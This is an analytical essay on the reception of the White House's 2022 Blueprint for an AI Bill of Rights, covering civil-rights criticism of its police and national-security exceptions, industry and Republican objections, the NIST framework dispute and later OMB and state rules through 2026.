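Albert Fox Cahn went further than the critics who wanted OSTP to remove the exceptions. His organisation, S.T.O.P., said on the day of the release that the Blueprint endorsed the use of AI for police surveillance and would speed up discrimination by making this seem normal. S.T.O.P. said the country needed broad bans on technologies like facial recognition. Gizmodo reported that other critics feared the document could normalise harmful uses of AI by the police and military.

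The Nexus of Privacy's *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"* traced the objection to the words "continuous" and "unchecked" in OSTP's warning against surveillance, because they implied that other surveillance was acceptable. Makers of gunshot detectors, for example, can say that their devices start working only when someone fires a gun and that there are checks on how police use them.

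OSTP said that nobody should use continuous surveillance in workplaces, public schools and public accommodations, but it did not mention streets, where much police surveillance happens. This wording leaves room for such surveillance, but it would be too strong to say that OSTP endorsed it. OSTP also wrote that people should avoid surveillance unless it is strictly necessary and proportionate, and that no one should use it to monitor protest in a way that limits civil rights. It cited New York's temporary ban on facial recognition in schools as an example of its principles in practice.

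A month later, Cahn (2022), in *Biden's AI Surveillance Blueprint*, made a different complaint, warning that any AI plan that "ignores the threat of AI policing" was bound to collapse. OSTP had accepted some surveillance as legitimate and asked for limits on it, so it had neither endorsed police surveillance nor ignored it. Anyone who thinks police should never have facial recognition would still disagree with that position, even if the disclaimer were removed. S.T.O.P. repeated its charge when it condemned President Trump's AI Action Plan, but it hasn't shown that the Blueprint led anyone to use more surveillance.

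### The reasons for the exceptions

OSTP gave two main reasons for the exceptions. Notice can ruin an investigation, because suspects who know that police are watching will behave differently. Defence and intelligence work involves classified information that foreign adversaries want.

These are good reasons to limit what agencies tell the public, but much weaker reasons to excuse an agency from checking that a system works, testing it for racial disparities, or having a person review its output. An agency can do all of that in secret. Elsewhere in the document, OSTP suggested that agencies give information they cannot publish to oversight bodies and to privacy and civil liberties officers. It also allowed confidential consultation on sensitive systems. OSTP could have used the same approach in the disclaimer instead of allowing that the principles might not apply at all.

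Yu was "extremely troubled" by the disclaimer, but he told the Brookings Institution audience that the Blueprint was still a major step forward, and that in the political landscape a document like this could not come out without a disclaimer. His explanation is probably right, since OSTP had spent months making sure that agencies across the government were comfortable with the text. But no agency is on record as having demanded the exception, and the need for an exception does not explain why it had to be so broad.

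Sorelle Friedler, the OSTP official on the panel, did not defend the disclaimer. After Yu raised it, she thanked the panellists and said the administration was trying to live up to the principles across the federal government. When Turner Lee later asked whether federal agencies had to go first, Friedler said they were already acting, and added that she thought trustworthy AI could become a competitive advantage for industry. Greco then criticised the exemption, but Friedler did not answer him directly because Turner Lee moved on to data privacy.

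### How later rules treated the same agencies

OMB took a different approach to law enforcement in its binding rules for federal agencies. The Policing Project, a research and advocacy centre at New York University's law school, had told OMB that federal law enforcement was using AI without adequate privacy protections, and in some cases without any policy or training. The centre's *White House AI Policy* (2024) welcomed the final memo of March 2024 because it did not exempt law enforcement. The memo bound the FBI and border officers as much as any other agency. The centre contrasted this with the Privacy Act of 1974, which gives law enforcement special exemptions, but still considered the memo far from perfect.

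OMB presumed that many police uses of AI, including facial recognition, crime forecasting and gunshot detection, affected people's rights. Agencies therefore had to test and monitor these systems like any others that affected rights. OMB still made some allowances for police work, such as not requiring an agency to let people opt out of a system it used solely for a criminal investigation. This approach is much closer to the narrow exception that OSTP's reasons could justify.

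The government continued to treat national security separately. OMB's memo did not cover intelligence agencies or national security systems. President Biden addressed those in a national security memorandum on 24 October 2024, and the White House published a framework of rules alongside it. The framework prohibited some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and required risk assessments and testing for other high-impact uses. Officials could waive some of these requirements. The framework was more specific than the ethics policies OSTP had relied on in 2022. It only partly met Williams's objection, because it restricted what agencies could use AI for but did not ban AI weapons.

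Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but this did not revoke the national security memorandum, a separate document. OMB's replacement memo of April 2025 still covered federal police and again excluded national security systems. It gave agencies until April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices for high-impact AI, and it appears to remain in force. The loss of the notice requirement matters here because people are unlikely to challenge a system they don't know about.

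Neither OMB memo covers state or local police, so neither would protect a New Yorker arrested by city police after a faulty facial recognition match.

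## Objections from industry and conservatives

Critics in business and the Republican Party worried that the government would eventually turn the Blueprint into law, whereas civil-rights groups mostly wanted it to be stronger.

### A divided industry

The trade associations disagreed with one another. BSA (2022), which represents makers of business software, applauded OSTP's work on the day of the release and thought it could increase public trust in AI. It also promoted its own method of impact assessment, in which a company works out what harm a high-risk system might do and how to limit it. The OSTP work that BSA applauded recommended similar assessments, which BSA already wanted.

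Chamber of Progress, a centre-left coalition of technology companies, agreed that nobody's data should make it harder for them to find a job or a home. But its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, thought the principles had a "blind spot" about what AI does well, such as removing harmful content, making vehicles safer and helping to discover cures. He pointed out that AI can also detect discrimination.

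The US Chamber of Commerce, a much larger business federation, was more hostile. Jordan Crenshaw of its technology centre warned that if policymakers turned some of the recommendations into rules, they could "handcuff" the country in competition with the rest of the world (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2022). Crenshaw preferred voluntary guidance like the NIST framework, although the Chamber wanted Congress to pass a national privacy law.

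### Whether existing law was enough

Daniel Castro directs the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants the country to adopt AI faster. In *White House AI Bill of Rights Is All Wrong*, he called the document "an insult to both AI and the Bill of Rights". He argued that businesses that use AI must still obey the laws against discrimination and unlawful surveillance, and that the Fourth Amendment already protects people from unreasonable government intrusion. In his view, Americans therefore didn't need new laws about algorithms, or even new guidelines.

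Castro also accused the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy of vilifying AI as "among the great challenges posed to democracy", which he thought would discourage graduates from careers in the field and help China. The accusation misrepresents the sentence he quoted, which described the challenge as the use of technology "in ways that threaten the rights of the American public". The next paragraph credited automated systems with "extraordinary benefits" for farming, storm forecasting and diagnosis. Kovacevich's milder version of the criticism is fairer, since the foreword covers the benefits in one paragraph while examples of harm appear throughout the technical companion.

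Venkatasubramanian, the former OSTP adviser, told Hendrix that people inside the government had also asked why the office was being so negative. He compared the protections to seat belts, which don't make cars worse and let people safely drive faster.

Castro's legal argument is better. OSTP agreed that civil-rights laws already protect people from discrimination, and in April 2023 four federal agencies promised to apply their existing powers to automated systems. In *US Law Enforcement Agencies Should Not Disproportionately Focus Their Authorities on AI* (2023), a statement from ITIF, the think tank's parent organisation, Castro's colleague Hodan Omaar agreed with the agencies that they needed no new civil-rights laws for AI and asked them to be just as strict about human decisions.

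People may be unable to use a law against algorithms, though, even if it covers them. Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings wrote that nobody knows how well companies follow civil-rights law in digital systems, because they usually hide the factors that drive their algorithms. She wanted the White House to create a commission to examine whether the old laws still work. A job applicant rejected by a screening tool may not know that software was involved or how it treated other applicants, and so has little reason to complain. The Blueprint's principle of notice and explanation would help people use the laws Castro relied on.

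Enforcement of those laws is also limited. Engler told Hendrix that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can act against an employer that uses a discriminatory hiring tool but not against the company that sells it. If a hundred employers use the same faulty tool, the commission has to pursue the employers. Venkatasubramanian replied that a Labor Department office can set hiring guidelines for federal contractors, which partly closes the gap. The ACLU of Oregon has since made a similar argument for the AI Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill that would add protections specific to AI.

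The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so it does not help someone whose landlord or private employer is watching them. Castro himself wanted Congress to pass a comprehensive data protection law, and had therefore accepted that existing law was inadequate on privacy, one of the Blueprint's five subjects.

### The definition and the NIST framework

Crenshaw complained that OSTP had defined "automated system" so broadly that "basic computing" could face the same oversight as highly complex systems. On 17 October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) published a letter to OSTP's new director, Arati Prabhakar, in which it added that the definition's open-ended list of examples created needless uncertainty. It also feared the wording would make it harder to agree on terms with American allies.

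Neither the statement nor the letter mentioned the second half of OSTP's test, which excludes any system that could not meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. OSTP also said that protective measures should be proportionate to the harm, so a low-risk system would need few.

But this limit is loose, because OSTP counted privacy as one of the rights and data collection as something an automated system might do. A supermarket's loyalty scheme is plausibly in scope, since it collects data on what customers buy, which can reveal an illness or a pregnancy. The Chamber exaggerated the problem but had good reason to ask for a clearer boundary.

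Republicans took up the complaint when they won control of the House. MeriTalk reported that on 20 January 2023 Frank Lucas and James Comer, who chaired the science and oversight committees, sent Prabhakar 17 questions and asked for answers by the end of the month. They said the Blueprint conflicted with the NIST framework on basic matters, including how to define AI and what makes a system trustworthy. In 2020 Congress had ordered NIST to write its framework, whereas OSTP had started the Blueprint on its own initiative. According to Akin Gump's *House GOP Leaders Voice Concerns about Conflicting Guidance on AI* (2023), the chairmen's staff had held a call with OSTP in December.

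NIST published the final framework six days after the letter. FedScoop's *GOP House committee leaders probe 'conflicting definitions' in NIST AI framework* compared the two definitions but gave the Blueprint's term as "autonomous systems" instead of "automated systems". "Autonomous" suggests machines acting on their own, while OSTP's term includes simple software that helps a person decide.

| | The Blueprint | The NIST framework |
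| --- | --- | --- |
| Term | Automated system | AI system |
| What the system does | Uses computation to determine outcomes, make or aid decisions, inform how policy is carried out, collect data or otherwise interact with people | Generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, for objectives that humans define |
| What the system must affect | Rights, opportunities or access to critical services | Any real or virtual environment |

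The definitions overlap, but neither contains the other. A tenant-screening tool that scores applicants fits both. A camera system that only records who enters a block of flats could fall under the Blueprint, but it probably isn't AI under NIST's definition because it makes no prediction or decision. AI that adjusts the machines in a factory fits NIST's definition but usually falls outside the Blueprint. NIST's wording is also quite broad. Read literally, it covers software that rejects any renter whose rent would exceed a third of their income, because the software makes a decision for an objective that a human has set.

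At the launch of the NIST framework, Nelson answered the Republicans by calling the two documents "complementary frameworks" and saying NIST had been "at the table" while OSTP wrote the Blueprint. Prabhakar replied in a letter obtained by FedScoop (*White House science adviser defends 'conflicting' AI frameworks released by Biden admin*). She wrote that the documents were "not contradictory", since the Blueprint does not define AI and deals with the broader set of automated systems.

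Prabhakar was right that two documents can cover different things without contradicting each other. President Biden later told officials, in a 2023 order, to draw on both for a single set of rules, which suggests they were compatible. But Lucas wasn't satisfied and told FedScoop that any discrepancy could confuse industry. A company still had to work out which document applied to which of its products.

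Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services was more moderate. She told FedScoop that the documents were inconsistent, but she wasn't sure this mattered much while neither was binding. Once a definition creates legal duties, she said, it "really matters". Another expert, whom FedScoop did not name, noted that the Blueprint does not distinguish the companies that create AI from those that use it. This is a weakness because OSTP usually addressed "designers, developers, and deployers" together, so a landlord and a software vendor could each conclude that the other should test the screening tool.

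The definitions probably don't explain why so many businesses preferred NIST's document, which lets them decide for themselves how much risk to accept.

### How open the process was

In its letter, the Chamber also complained that OSTP had not consulted openly enough. It said OSTP's only formal request for information was about biometrics "and not artificial intelligence". That request did cover biometric technologies that use AI, such as facial recognition, but OSTP never issued one on credit scoring, hiring software in general or most of the other systems in the Blueprint.

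The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had also held the panels and listening sessions it announced in 2021 and taken comments by email on any use of AI, according to its *Listening to the American People*. The panellists included the heads of Pymetrics, which sells hiring software, and ID.me, which verifies people's identities. OSTP also met privately with Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Chamber, including the Chamber's AI working group. The Chamber's technology centre had sent a response on biometrics.

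The Chamber had opportunities to give its views but apparently never had a draft to comment on. In its account, OSTP mentions no public draft and says that some of its meetings were about the Blueprint while others provided only general context. Lucas and Comer pointed out that NIST, by contrast, had held workshops, issued open requests for information and published several drafts. If OSTP had published a draft, it could have heard the objections to its definition before the release instead of on the day. The criticism is fair, though a closed process matters less for advice than for binding rules.

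### From advice to rules

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce examined the non-binding paper so closely because it feared that the advice would become law. It worried most about independent audits. OSTP wanted outside evaluators, including journalists and third-party auditors, to have "unfiltered access to the full system". The Chamber called this pointless while there were no agreed standards for auditing AI.

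Without standards, two auditors could examine the same hiring tool and reach opposite conclusions, and its maker could not know in advance what would pass. This is a good reason to delay making audits compulsory, but a weaker reason not to recommend them, because OSTP intended its expectations as a starting point for technical standards in each sector. On trade secrets, Prabhakar pointed out that the Blueprint and the NIST framework both called for protecting intellectual property during an evaluation.

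The Chamber also said that OSTP should not have mixed data privacy with AI, because they are different issues. Engler's argument in Brookings was better. He welcomed the privacy principle because the way companies collect data is closely tied to the harm their algorithms do. A tenant-screening score, for example, can be wrong because somebody put another person's eviction in the applicant's file.

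In August 2023, while civil-rights groups were urging Biden to make the principles binding, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed Freedom of Information Act requests about the Blueprint. It wanted to know whether OSTP and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, were using the document in procurement. The Chamber (2023) said it had already filed six requests about the Blueprint without getting an adequate answer. Its executive Tom Quaadman argued that agencies should not treat the Blueprint as policy, because OSTP itself had called it a white paper and not government policy.

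Quaadman was right in principle that OSTP could not credibly assure companies that the document was nonbinding if agencies were using it to decide whose software to buy. But the statement did not name any agency that had done so.

The Chamber's prediction came partly true in March 2024, when OMB put some of the Blueprint's language into binding rules for the government's own AI. However, OMB had first published a draft and received comments, as the Blueprint's critics had wanted OSTP to do.

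### Competition with China

Jonah Cader, a graduate fellow at Stanford and a former McKinsey consultant, turned the complaint about cost into one about national security. In *White House AI 'Bill of Rights' may risk national security*, he argued that the United States leads in AI because its companies can innovate quickly. If they had to consult communities, test systems in advance, pay for independent evaluations and keep humans available, he said, start-ups might take years to launch instead of weeks or months. He argued that China would then catch up, both commercially and militarily.

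Cader's best point is that OSTP wants systems to avoid discrimination but doesn't choose a way to measure it. Cader cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's list of 21 definitions of fairness, which can conflict. For example, a lender could approve the same share of applicants from two groups or apply the same cut-off for predicted risk to everyone, but it generally can't do both if the groups' predicted risks differ. OSTP refers to "unjustified" differences but leaves that choice to others.

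Cader also objected that companies might have to retrain their models every time a user withdrew consent for the use of their data. That would be very expensive for a firm like Netflix. But OSTP asked companies to respect such decisions "to the greatest extent possible", and to use other privacy safeguards where they couldn't. Those safeguards could include the techniques that Cader proposed as an alternative to regulation, such as training a model on people's devices without collecting their data centrally, or adding statistical noise to conceal individuals. These techniques protect privacy but don't prevent discrimination, such as a hiring model rejecting qualified women.

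The larger problem with the security argument is that Cader treated the Blueprint as though it were law. Anyone could ignore it without penalty, and OSTP had made an exception for defence and intelligence. Cader also quoted the definition of an automated system without its limit on scope, then asked what modern electronic product it would not cover. The argument is reasonable as a warning about a badly written future law, but Cader did not estimate what compliance would cost or how much it would slow anyone down.

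By 2024 the criticism had shifted to Executive Order 14110. Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute who had served on the Chamber's AI commission, testified against the order to a House subcommittee. He made the same comparison with China and again asked for flexible, risk-based guidance. He also objected that the president was exceeding his legal powers, which would have made little sense as a criticism of a white paper. He wanted Congress to override state and local AI laws that created a "confusing patchwork".

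### The critics in 2026

Colorado has now drafted rules of the kind Crenshaw warned about in 2022. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state to give businesses at least a year to comply instead of having the rules start on 1 January 2027. The Chamber especially objects to a presumption that an automated recommendation about someone materially influenced the final decision if the decision-maker looked at the recommendation and the decision agrees with it. Crenshaw argues that this would apply even when a trained reviewer had reached the same conclusion independently.

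The Chamber also wants Colorado to exempt tools that only apply fixed cut-offs, arguing that they exercise no discretion. This is a more precise version of the old complaint about "basic computing." The exemption would apply to software that rejects renters by the one-third rule, which the Blueprint covers. The Chamber is right that a human chose the rule, but a renter can still lose a home because the software has the wrong income on file.

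Industry has also continued to object to audits. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026), speaking for the Chamber, told New York's city council not to require third-party validation before a company can sell or use an AI system. He suggested that the council limit such duties to high-risk uses and ask for risk assessments and documentation instead of approval.

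Much of the industry's effort now goes into replacing state laws with a single federal one. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that a bipartisan House proposal in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years. But technology companies have lost the fight over state laws in the Senate and in Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

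In 2022, Castro said that Americans needed no new laws to protect their civil liberties from algorithms. He is still confident in general laws, but he now wants Congress to pass a light national framework for AI, largely to stop states from writing their own. When the Trump White House sent Congress its recommendations for AI legislation in March, he responded with *White House Gives Congress the Right Blueprint for AI Policy*, which praised the plan for targeting real harms such as fraud and for overriding burdensome state AI laws while letting states enforce laws that apply to everyone.

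In the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), Castro also called for serious investment in testing, monitoring and accountability, all of which OSTP had recommended. However, he was writing mainly about cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and he opposed slowing development.

The November elections made stricter laws more likely. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says that many members of the new Congress want heavy regulation, but that the president could veto any bill. Londono hopes this will produce a lighter law.

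In the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), Castro describes a choice between two bipartisan alliances. One unites progressives like Senator Bernie Sanders with populists like Steve Bannon, and would probably restrict AI development and data centres. The other, which Castro prefers, would speed up adoption and add some safeguards, including fair electricity charges for data centres, environmental standards and more federal money for safety research. None of these measures would help a renter or job applicant whom an algorithm had wrongly rejected. To protect them, Castro still relies on the general laws he pointed to in 2022.
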